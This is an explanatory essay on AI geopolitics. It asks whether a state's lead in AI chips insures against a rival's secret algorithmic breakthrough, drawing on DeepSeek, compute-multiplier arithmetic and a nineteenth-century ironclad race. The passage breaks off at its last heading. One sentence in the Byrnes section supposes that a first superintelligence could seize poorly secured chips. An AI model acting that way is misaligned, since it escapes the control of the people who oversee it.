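# Compute superiority as a hedge against a rival's hidden algorithmic breakthrough

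## What the hedge is and what it is meant to insure against

A state competing with another over artificial intelligence (AI) may fear that its rival has secretly discovered a much better way to build AI systems. One proposed answer is to hold far more computing power than the rival. The state cannot copy a method it has never seen, but once the method leaks or appears in print, or someone else discovers it, the state's own laboratories can run it at a larger scale than the rival can. Supporters treat the surplus as a hedge, much as an investor buys one holding to limit the loss on another. The main case is the United States, which has more advanced AI chips than China, but the reasoning applies to any two rivals with unequal computing power.

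### Compute and algorithmic advances

"Compute" means computing power, which in AI comes mostly from specialised chips such as the graphics processors (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Developers use some of it for experiments, many of which fail. They use more for training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers, or parameters, over a very large body of examples until the model performs well. They also use it for inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or do work.

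All else equal, a model improves steadily as its developer puts more compute into training, a pattern known as a scaling law. Since 2024, developers have also built reasoning models, which produce many intermediate steps before an answer. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim point out in the RAND commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that these models also perform better with more compute at inference, when the model is being used.

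An algorithmic advance is a method that gets more capability from the same compute, so it can partly substitute for more chips. Examples include a change to a model's design, a new training procedure, or more efficient use of a chip's memory. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as a function of the compute budget, p = f(b), so an advance replaces f with a higher curve. The size of this shift is the compute multiplier. A method has a multiplier of m if f_new(b) = f_old(m × b), meaning the old method would have needed m times the compute to do as well.

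*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and costs $10 million to train. With a multiplier of 2, the same model would cost $5 million. Amodei writes that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and once in a while of about 10. These gains compound. Lin and Heim estimate that the required compute halved every eight months on average over twelve years, which makes eighteen halvings, or a factor of about 262,000. It is therefore not unusual for a rival to have a somewhat better method. The hedge is meant to insure against a large jump that only one side has made.

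Effective compute is physical compute times the efficiency multiplier of the methods in use. If laboratory A has 100,000 chips and laboratory B has 20,000 of the same kind, A's lead in physical compute is 5 to 1.

| Situation | A's effective compute | B's effective compute | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old method | 100,000 | 20,000 | A, 5 to 1 |
| Only B has a method with multiplier 3 | 100,000 | 60,000 | A, 1.7 to 1 |
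| Only B has a method with multiplier 10 | 100,000 | 200,000 | B, 2 to 1 |
| Both have the method with multiplier 10 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | A, 5 to 1 |

B overtakes A only if its private multiplier is larger than A's compute lead, and A regains the whole lead once it has the method too. The table assumes, in A's favor, that the method works as well on 100,000 chips as on 20,000 and that A can switch every chip to it at once. Even so, it illustrates the basic idea of the hedge, that an efficient method helps poorer laboratories reach an old level of performance and richer ones reach a new one.

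### What the other side can see

How soon A learns the method depends a good deal on what B lets out.

B may publish its breakthrough. DeepSeek, a Chinese company from Hangzhou, did this in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained an existing model on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model was rewarded for correct final answers in the right format and was not shown worked solutions written by people. Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of a first version, R1-Zero, on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek published the algorithm and its settings and let anyone download the model's parameters, but did not release the training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the paper's peer reviewers, told Science News in *A look under the hood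 of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

B may also show the result and keep the method secret. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, it advertised the model's scores, including a rank in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says little about the training beyond the phrase "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" (reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward). OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, and the explanation quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* lists "competitive advantage" among the reasons. Competitors still learned that such results were possible and roughly what kind of training produced them. This secrecy has become common. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed account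 of GPT-2 in 2019 with its almost empty account of GPT-4 in 2023.

Finally, B may show nothing. A hidden breakthrough is an algorithmic advance whose method and results are both unknown to the other side. Nobody has confirmed an example in AI, but that does not show that they are rare, because the evidence needed to confirm one, such as a leaked document, a test score or a defector's account, would also end the secrecy. Every new method presumably goes through a hidden period between the day it works inside a laboratory and the day an outsider first sees a result. The dispute is over how long that period can last and how much a rival can do in that time.

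### The hedge, step by step

The case for the hedge is a prediction about what follows a rival's discovery. With the two laboratories from the table, it runs like this:

1. B finds a method with a large compute multiplier. If the multiplier exceeds A's compute lead, B pulls ahead.
2. The method reaches A. B publishes it, someone leaks or steals it, A works it out from B's visible results, or A's own researchers find it independently. The general name for this spread is diffusion.
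3. A moves its compute to the method and runs it at a larger scale than B can.
4. A's lead returns at roughly its old size.

The catch-up time is the time from B's first use of the method until A runs it at scale. The four steps don't stop B from making the discovery or protect A during the catch-up time. As a hedge, a compute lead therefore helps A only after a delay, and its value depends on how long the delay is and what B can do in the meantime.

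Lin and Heim describe the third step, writing that companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips "can leverage these same discoveries to train even more powerful models". They add that these companies gain only if they have not already made similar breakthroughs in private. Amodei also expected American and Chinese laboratories to soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency ideas to training runs that cost billions. He competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, which is a reason to check his numbers carefully.

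All three were writing about methods that DeepSeek had already published. If a breakthrough is hidden, A has no paper to read and no result to imitate, so it loses the two easiest routes in the second step. For unpublished methods, Pilz and colleagues name leaks, parallel innovation and employees who change companies. Those routes are real, but none has a fixed schedule.

The hedge still appeals to governments because it does not depend on warning. If a government could rely on its intelligence service to spot the rival's discovery, it could wait and respond. A hidden breakthrough gives no such warning, and a state that starts buying chips and building data centres after the surprise will probably have them too late. In Senate testimony titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) urged the United States to prepare for contingencies that include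 a technological surprise in which "the Chinese get ahead". Compute suits that kind of planning because its owner need not guess which method the rival will find, so long as the owner's chips can run it.

The chips are also useful if no surprise comes. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed their everyday uses in remarks quoted by Kahn (2025) in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*: more training, more experiments, more attempts at each question, and groups of AI agents that check one another's answers. Resilience is another preparation that works without warning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend it in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on the ideas that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and they regard an all-out race to be first as itself a danger to the United States.

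### The DeepSeek shock

The question became public in January 2025 because of DeepSeek, a company that had hidden rather little. In December 2024 it had released V3, a general-purpose language model that its researchers judged comparable to the leading closed American models of the day. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with 671 billion parameters divided into many specialised parts. Only 37 billion are active for any one fragment of text, which saves a great deal of compute. R1, built on V3, followed in January. It scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.7% for o1. DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports because OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China.

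The price attracted more attention than the scores. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the final training of V3 at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had adapted to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The researchers said this figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, but much of the commentary ignored that and compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American companies. A fairer comparison is with one finished model, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training Amodei put at a few tens of millions of dollars. The reinforcement-learning stage that turned V3 into R1 cost only $294,000 more. DeepSeek disclosed that number in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed account of R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model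 Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday, 27 January, as investors reasoned that if good models needed so few chips, the world would buy fewer of them. The company lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company according to the Reuters story in Gulf Today, *DeepSeek's AI model jolts global tech firms* (2025). The Nasdaq index closed more than 3% down. *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025) reported that President Donald Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry and welcomed cheaper methods.

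A dispute followed over export controls, the American rules that have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and so help preserve the compute lead. Critics said DeepSeek's success showed that the controls had failed or had made things worse. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California quoted by Kahn, argued that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. Lin and Heim replied that leading American companies also pursue efficiency, and that a shortage of chips limits how many ideas a laboratory can try. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint.

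DeepSeek's actual compute was also in doubt. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had secretly obtained 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Amodei could not verify the reports, but took them to mean 50,000 chips of several related types, some bought legally. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies held. If he was right, the public had mistaken a rival with moderately less compute for one with hardly any.

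V3 was probably not a breakthrough even in the ordinary sense. Google had used mixture-of-experts designs in 2020, the French company Mistral used one in January 2024, and DeepSeek published its own variant that same month. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture did not come out of the blue, though it admits the benefit of hindsight. Amodei also thought V3 was in line with existing trends. By his own estimates, the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models. V3 would therefore have been on trend if it cost an eighth as much to train as those models had a year earlier. He did consider it new that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

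The DeepSeek shock was a surprise about published methods, so it gives little direct evidence about a secret breakthrough, though it made one easier to imagine. Writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in autumn 2026, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes Americans as "still living in the DeepSeek shock". Chinese models trail by months on general benchmarks, yet people ask whether China has a secret advantage that the benchmarks miss. Qian considers most of the evidence for that fear ill-informed. The fear still matters in policy because Amodei and others now argue that the United States can safely slow its AI development only by as much as it leads. If a hidden breakthrough made that lead smaller than it looks, a dependable hedge would make the difference matter less.

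### Five questions

Whether the hedge is dependable turns on five questions:

- How fast do other laboratories copy a method once they can read about it or see its results?
- How long can a laboratory keep a method secret when it shows the outside world neither the method nor the results?
- Does a large algorithmic advance multiply the value of extra compute, or does it replace the need for it?
- How large is the compute lead, and how quickly can its owner redirect it to a new method?
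- Does the rival's head start stay the same size until the copy arrives, or does it grow?

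## The case that a large compute lead blunts a secret breakthrough

Supporters of the hedge base their argument on how new methods usually spread, and Pilz, Heim and Brown formalized that argument in a model. Heim has since made it in the policy debate as a researcher at RAND, an American policy research institute.

### From investment to performance

Pilz and colleagues start with a developer who invests i dollars in training compute. Chips convert the money into a number of operations, b = f_h(i). Algorithms convert the operations into performance, as in the earlier p = f(b), with f now labelled f_a. Putting one function inside the other gives

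p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

where f_c is what they call compute investment efficiency. By performance they mean something a developer can measure directly, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word of a test text. Whether the model can write a working program depends on performance too, but less predictably, and a new skill may appear abruptly as performance rises.

Both f_h and f_a improve over time, which shifts the whole curve f_c and has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance. At that rate of improvement, a developer who still spent $1,000 in 2021 got the equivalent of a $200,000 training run at 2017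 efficiency.

The large investor keeps its lead because both effects come from the same shift. Performance rises with investment, so at any date the developer who invests more has the better model, whatever the exact shape of the curve. Diminishing returns may narrow the gap but can't reverse the order. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an unnamed "Capability X" that appears above a certain level of performance. The largest investor reaches it first, a mid-sized company reaches it after further improvements in efficiency, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the largest investor is well beyond it.

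The argument needs four assumptions:

- Every developer has equal access to each advance.
- Each developer's investment stays constant.
- Developers can use only the models they train themselves.
- Performance has no ceiling, so extra compute always buys a better model.

The assumption that investment stays constant is false, but growth in investment has so far favored the leaders. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, an increase that smaller developers couldn't match. The assumption that developers use only their own models is also false. Companies rent out their models, publish them or lose them to thieves, which could help either side. A ceiling on performance would let the side with less compute catch up, whether or not anyone had kept a breakthrough secret.

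When one side has a hidden breakthrough, the assumption of equal access no longer holds. The two sides get different performance from the same compute, so the larger investor no longer automatically has the better model. Pilz and colleagues considered unequal access, but they expected it to favor large investors, who can hire the best researchers and often find advances first. The hedge has to work in the opposite case, in which the side with fewer chips finds the better method.

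### When only the rival has the method

The earlier comparison of laboratories with 100,000 and 20,000 chips is an example of a general rule. If state A has L times the compute of state B, and B has a secret method that multiplies its effective compute by m, then A's lead in effective compute is L/m until A also has the method, when it returns to L. B is ahead only if m exceeds L, and only until A has the method.

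Suppose A has 8 times as much compute as B. If B has a secret method that makes its compute 4 times as effective, A still leads by a factor of 8/4 = 2. If the method makes B's compute 24 times as effective, B leads by a factor of 24/8 = 3 until A runs the same method at scale, which restores A's eightfold lead.

A can cancel B's 24-fold advantage with a crude copy of the method worth only a threefold gain, because A's eightfold compute lead multiplied by 3 is 24. If A's laboratories already have an unpublished method of their own with a multiplier of 3, the two sides are level from the start. B therefore pulls ahead only if the ratio of its private multiplier to A's exceeds A's compute lead.

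A 24-fold secret would be very large by the standards of ordinary research. To reach it, B would have to make one discovery of each size that Amodei describes (1.2 × 2 × 10) and keep all three secret while A found nothing comparable. At RAND's rate of one halving every eight months, an eightfold compute lead is worth two years of algorithmic progress, and a 24-fold advance about three. B would therefore have to get two years ahead of A in methods to draw level.

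That is the best quantitative argument for the hedge, but it shows only that a rival working at the normal pace would take a long time to overcome a large compute lead. The average rate of progress is drawn from methods that people published or that researchers could measure. It puts no limit on the size of a single discovery, and it leaves out discoveries that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

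### What the catch-up time consists of

The catch-up time has four parts, and extra chips help with some of them more than others.

| Stage | What A has to do | Effect of a compute lead |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Find out that a better method exists, and roughly what it is | Small; more experiments improve the odds of rediscovery |
| Reproducing | Get a version working, then check that it still works at larger scale | Large; A can run many trials at once |
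| Retraining | Train a new model with the method | Moderate; a large run still takes months |
| Deploying | Put the new model to work | Large; A can run more copies |

A laboratory that learns a rival's method still needs time to train a model with it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, supposes that a laboratory instantly understands a competitor's innovation on the day of its release. The laboratory still has to launch a new training run, which the essay assumes takes about three months, and the competitor gains further ground in the meantime. The essay makes this point about poorer laboratories chasing richer ones, but the same delay applies to a rich laboratory chasing a poor one.

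How long it takes to reproduce a method depends partly on how much of it people can write down. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Chris Miller, author of a history of the semiconductor industry, asked Heim whether algorithms are like recipes that anyone can follow or depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up only by doing the work. Heim replied that chip-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Thieves have taken blueprints from ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chip-making machines, without being able to use them fully. Heim thought tacit knowledge might matter less in AI because the field is much younger. If he is right, A's researchers could move from a leaked description to a working system fairly quickly.

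Suppose, for illustration, that reproduction takes three months, retraining three and deployment one. If A learns of the method on the day B first uses it, B is ahead for seven months. If A takes two years to learn of it, B is ahead for 31 months, and halving every later stage would save A only three and a half. The supporters' case is therefore much stronger for methods that leak than for methods that stay hidden, because extra chips do the least to shorten the time A takes to learn of the method.

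B's head start may also be shorter than it seems. B has to test its method and train a full model before the method helps it much, and if word gets out during that work, A can begin copying before B has anything to show. Theft could shorten the head start further. Heim pointed out that training may take tens of thousands of chips but produces a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. If A stole B's file, it could run the model at once on its larger stock of chips, without understanding how B trained it.

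Once A has the method, supporters expect it to use the gain to build better models instead of saving money. Amodei's account of the industry supports this. He writes that when a method cuts the cost of training, companies spend more on training because a more capable system is worth so much to them. He also explains why a compute lead may look useless just after a new kind of training appears. In early 2025 companies were spending so little on the reinforcement-learning stage of reasoning models that going from $100,000 to $1 million produced huge gains, and several companies could afford to compete. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass as spending rose into the hundreds of millions and billions. On that view, a poorer rival does best when a method is new and spending on it is small, and the hedge becomes more useful as spending grows.

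### Copying in both directions

For A's lead to return to its old size, copying has to help A as much as it helps B. Epoch AI's essay considers whether "compute-poor" companies, with around a tenth of the leaders' compute, can make up the difference by using what they have more efficiently. That depends on whether their methods of saving compute help them more than they help the leaders. If both sides gain equally, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap".

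Large and small laboratories appear to copy each other. Small laboratories reconstruct what large ones have done, and large ones read the academic literature and study models that smaller companies release. Researchers also move in both directions, from OpenAI to the French company Mistral and from universities to OpenAI. Higher pay probably draws more of them to the richer laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. Researchers who take methods with them when they change jobs therefore have some reason to join the companies with more compute.

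Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the main exception, and it helps the side that is behind. Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Ordinarily this weakens A's lead, because B can train on the outputs of A's better models. After a breakthrough by B, A could train on the outputs of B's model if B offered it to the public, but not if B were a state that kept it to itself.

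The essay's author also doubts that laboratories with less compute will make the big discoveries. They may have good reason to try risky ideas that save a lot of compute, while a leader may stick to a familiar recipe rather than risk an enormous training run. But most of the compute that AI companies buy goes into experiments, and the leaders can run more of them. The author credits modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models to OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Lin and Heim make a similar point in their RAND commentary, arguing that if scarcity led to better ideas, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field.

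So a compute lead might protect A in two ways, by making a breakthrough on B's side less likely and by reducing its effect if it happens. The evidence for the first claim is thin. The examples are famous methods with well-known origins, and OpenAI and Google had more money and researchers as well as more chips, so it is hard to say how much the chips contributed. The essay's author also concedes that compute-poor laboratories might still compete at the frontier "if there are big algorithmic breakthroughs like reasoning models", which is the event the hedge is supposed to protect against.

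The two-way argument is stronger for methods that circulate, because it relies on published papers, public models and people who are free to change jobs. Heim, complaining about American security, told ChinaTalk that an outsider could go to the right parties in San Francisco and walk out with "huge compute efficiency multipliers". His remark is good evidence that methods leak out of American companies, but the hedge requires them to leak out of the rival's laboratories, which may be harder to get into.

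### Total compute and the best single model

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim also predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and he advised policymakers not to panic when it happened. A year later, Epoch AI still found Chinese models somewhat behind. Heim noted that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models, so a country with much less compute can still train a few very good ones. He compared it to a manufacturer with fewer production lines, which can still build a flagship product but can't make it as cheaply, sell it as widely or try out as many others.

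The two sides may divide their compute differently, which complicates the rule about multipliers. Suppose A has eight times B's compute but puts 5% of it into its largest training run, while B puts in 40%. The two runs are then the same size, so even a secret 1.2-fold improvement gives B the better model. A's surplus gives it plenty of room to respond by moving chips from other uses into a larger run. But an eightfold compute lead protects against a secret fourfold improvement only if A uses its chips for the same purpose as B.

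Heim concluded that total compute matters more than having the best model. He compared AI systems to "virtual employees" doing work that people do at a computer. The number a country can employ depends on its compute. He put the American advantage at roughly ten to one, though the shares in his chart, 77% of the total against 12%, imply about six to one. The United States could put its additional AI workers into drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. China might match the best American model for a while, but Heim considered the narrow gap in test scores "neither permanent nor strategically decisive".

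This suggests that if B made a secret breakthrough, its better model would do limited damage because B could run relatively few copies of it. The argument has some force in areas where the number of copies matters. Pilz and colleagues observe that even when the leader's models are barely better than anyone else's, it can run many more of them to look for weaknesses in its own computer networks. But they also warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have the advantage however many copies the defender runs.

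The argument is weaker when the breakthrough is large, for two reasons. First, many weaker workers can't always replace a few stronger ones, particularly in direct contests. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of algorithmic trading and litigation, where a small edge over an opponent can bring most of the winnings. Second, methods that make training cheaper usually make inference cheaper too, as Amodei notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored the original GPT-4 on almost every test fifteen months later, at about a tenth of the price. If B's 24-fold method also cut the compute needed to run a model of a given quality by a factor of 24, B could run three times as many such models as A with an eighth of the chips. As with training, A would keep its advantage in numbers only if its compute lead exceeded B's efficiency gain.

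Heim's point is a good one for the case he was writing about, in which rivals have models of similar quality and use broadly similar methods. He told ChinaTalk that architectures needing little compute would be "a bigger challenge" to the whole approach, although he thought a great deal would have to change before they appeared.

### The Gloire and the Warrior

The closest historical precedent for the hedge is a nineteenth-century British naval policy. Britain had the world's largest navy and the largest shipbuilding industry, and France repeatedly tried to overcome both with better ships. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) quotes a description of the British government's golden rule as "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate". Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for British warship design, argued that a country with so large a navy had no interest in introducing an expensive new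 class of ship "until such a course is forced upon her" by a foreign power. Once a foreign power had introduced one, Britain had to follow immediately.

In March 1858 the French navy ordered the first three of a new class of armored steamships, led by the Gloire. They had wooden hulls covered with about four and a half inches of iron. Their designer, Stanislas Dupuy de Lôme, promised that one such ship among a fleet of wooden vessels would be like a lion in a flock of sheep. Britain responded by ordering HMS Warrior in May 1859. The Warrior was nearly twice the size of the Gloire, carried more guns and had a hull made entirely of iron. It entered service in the summer of 1861, about a year after the Gloire's sea trials.

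The naval historian Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, treats the delay as deliberate. British officials let the French go first because Britain's maritime industry was far larger and could expect to out-build them if necessary. Britain did out-build them. In 1860 France ordered ten more seagoing ironclads and nine armored floating batteries, as much as its yards could handle, and finished the ironclads only between 1865 and 1867. A popular account, StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*, counts five French and four British ironclads in commission in 1862, five and eleven in 1864, and sixteen and thirty-four in 1870. Its dates are rough, since it lists a British ironclad in commission a year before the Warrior was, but its trend matches the historians' accounts. Breemer concludes that once Britain had committed its iron and shipbuilding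 industries, the balance was even worse for France than before the Gloire.

This example strongly supports the hedge, because the weaker side invented a method that cancelled the stronger side's existing advantage, and the stronger side copied it and built more. In this comparison, chips correspond to the shipyards and ironworks, and trained models to the ships. The owner of the chips may even be better placed than the Admiralty was. Walker hesitated to innovate partly because armored ships would make Britain's huge wooden fleet obsolete, whereas a new training method can usually run on chips the owner already has.

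Britain's policy of waiting looks less calculated in Breemer's account than in Lambert's. Walker had at first played down the French "experiment", arguing that armored ships would be too heavy and unstable and that better guns would soon defeat the armor. When more reports arrived, the head of the Admiralty, Sir John Pakington, said he was "mortified and vexed". Britain did choose to wait, but it also misjudged the new ships, and its shipyards made up for both the delay and the misjudgment.

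Shipyards did not protect Britain while the Warrior was under construction. Lambert explains that France designed its first ironclads to attack the dockyards on which British naval power depended. In 1860 the French ambassador in London warned that France would destroy the dockyards if Britain did not support the French side in a dispute over the Danubian Principalities, in what is now Romania. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, spent much of the extra money he raised on fortifying the dockyards, and Britain kept its superiority in conventional warships. Both measures helped protect Britain until the copies were ready. A compute lead offers no such protection during the catch-up period, so other protection would be needed.

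The greatest difference is that the Gloire was not a secret, whereas a training run is much harder for outsiders to observe. A British officer, Lieutenant Colonel Claremont, visited the Toulon yard during construction, watched the French fire at iron plates, and reported the number of guns and the engine's power. Britain had also prepared its own ironclad design by March 1858, the month France placed its order. Steam engines, iron plating and explosive shells were all familiar by then, and the French achievement was to combine them in a single large warship. Britain therefore needed almost no time to learn what France had done, and had already completed part of the work of reproducing it.

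Britain's larger industry did not always copy quickly, either. In 1872, France laid down the first armored warship to make extensive use of steel, and British yards took seven years to follow. Britain launched its first ship with breech-loading guns in open armored mountings in 1887, ten years after the French. Neither technology was hidden. Britain was slow because its steel was of uneven quality, its manufacturers had invested heavily in iron, and its navy was satisfied with muzzle-loading guns. The delays did little harm because France had cut its naval budget by a quarter to pay for its army after Prussia defeated it in 1870, and no responsible British leader still expected to fight the French at sea.

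## The case that the hedge can fail

Britain could safely copy the Gloire slowly because the ship was no secret, naval strength still depended on shipyards and ironworks, and France did not attack while the Warrior was under construction. Critics of the compute hedge doubt that a state would be as lucky with AI. Some think a secret method could be worth more than a lead in chips. Others think the copy would come too late, or that the hedge protects a lead that matters less than people suppose.

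### A secret worth more than the chips

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that stealing American laboratories' unpublished methods would help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. If the Americans kept those methods to themselves, he thought, their advantage could easily equal 10 to 100 times the compute. He was arguing that American laboratories should guard their secrets better, but if unpublished methods can outweigh chips for the United States, they can also do so for a rival, and the hedge could then fail.

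Part of Aschenbrenner's estimate comes from the trend in compute efficiency, which he put at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly three. At that rate, a laboratory that hid every improvement while its competitors found none would need two years to build a tenfold advantage and four years to build a hundredfold one. The rest comes from a jump he expected when laboratories ran short of training data, which he thought would happen soon. Beyond this "data wall", he thought, extra compute would not produce a better model. A laboratory without a way past the wall could not catch up with one that had found it, however many chips it owned, so no compute multiplier would describe the new method's advantage.

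He also thought labs could protect such secrets. Perhaps only a few dozen people at a lab need the implementation details of any one breakthrough. Quantitative trading firms keep their edge, even though people in the business told him that an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. AI companies had published almost everything until a couple of years before he wrote, and he thought this explained why so many of them had good models. He expected much wider gaps between them once they stopped publishing.

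Those gaps have not appeared. He named reinforcement learning as one of the routes past the data wall. OpenAI announced o1, which relied on it, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable method four months later. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute. The new methods have also used many chips. Qian cites an estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026.

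Aschenbrenner also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. He can therefore answer that the narrow gap is evidence that secrets have been hard to keep, and weaker evidence of what a well-kept one would be worth. If the United States had sixteen times as much compute, a secret method that made China's compute ten times as effective would still leave the United States ahead by 1.6 to 1 in effective compute, but a hundredfold gain would put China ahead by about 6 to 1. His claim would look wrong if a laboratory kept a major method to itself for a year or more and competitors with more chips stayed level anyway.

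One common explanation for why the side with fewer chips would make the discovery is scarcity, to which Angela Zhang attributed DeepSeek's efficiency. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, which reported training a competitive model for $3 million on a couple of thousand chips, against an estimated $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4. Some of that difference is ordinary progress, because GPT-4 was the older model. Hampton's more worrying point is that Chinese researchers could start to progress faster than American ones if they made a single discovery comparable to the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. Researchers attribute about 20% of the algorithmic progress in language models since 2017 to that one invention.

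*China is running multiple AI races* (2026), by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, describes innovations that compute scarcity has produced in China. DeepSeek's V3.2 model uses a form of sparse attention, which skips many of the comparisons a model would otherwise make between pieces of text. Moonshot, another Chinese company, trains a reasoning model with low-precision numbers that take up less memory. Chan thinks these innovations are real, although he allows that distillation from American models may account for some of the performance. The innovations show that laboratories with less compute can find efficient methods, but because they are public, they leave open whether those laboratories could hide such methods.

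Hampton considers a Chinese leap possible but unlikely, partly because researchers need compute to test new ideas. He mentions a Chinese laboratory that was working on techniques similar to those in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but could apply them only to clips a few seconds long. Chinese executives made the same complaint at a Beijing conference, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. They said that American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger and that their shortage of compute forced them to concentrate on current projects. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%. A shortage may push a laboratory to use compute more efficiently but leave it too little to look for anything radically new.

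Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, thinks the radically new method would need very little compute. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field, and that a different kind of AI will. His evidence is the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, which he believes all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain that evolved on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. He guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to train such a system from scratch to human level, which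 is about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022.

If Byrnes is right, a compute lead would no longer determine who can build the best AI, because tens of thousands of people or groups could afford to train it. There would also be little warning. Byrnes thinks that getting from a system that looks irrelevant to a superintelligent one would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which the developers would finish in two years at most. He expects much of the groundwork to appear in public papers, where outsiders would overlook it because language models would still be more useful.

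Chips would keep some value even then. Byrnes expects that the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level systems, so the country with the most chips could run the most copies. But he also thinks the first superintelligence could seize poorly secured chips, so a large surplus that a state bought as insurance might end up running someone else's AI.

Byrnes accepts that he would be wrong if language models scaled to superintelligence, and he expects to find out quite soon. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes his order of events without assuming that language models will reach superintelligence. The commenter expects a crude, wasteful version of the new method to work first on a huge cluster. That version would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, so the cluster's owner would reach superintelligence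 first. Byrnes replies that the crude versions will do nothing impressive until work on the method is almost finished.

So they disagree about whether the method would work badly at large scale before it worked efficiently at small scale. Another commenter argued that it would, because evolution proceeds by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were useful on their own. Someone else pointed out that the steam engine also developed in steps, yet a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is added.

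Aschenbrenner and Byrnes challenge different steps of the hedge. Aschenbrenner's tenfold and hundredfold secrets affect the first step, in which the rival pulls ahead, but the side with more compute could still regain its lead once the secret got out. In Byrnes's gaming GPU scenario, the last step fails because both sides could train the same AI. Defenders of the hedge say that neither case is typical. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", meaning that laboratories discover better methods by running experiments and then get more from those methods by using more chips.

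### A copy that arrives too late

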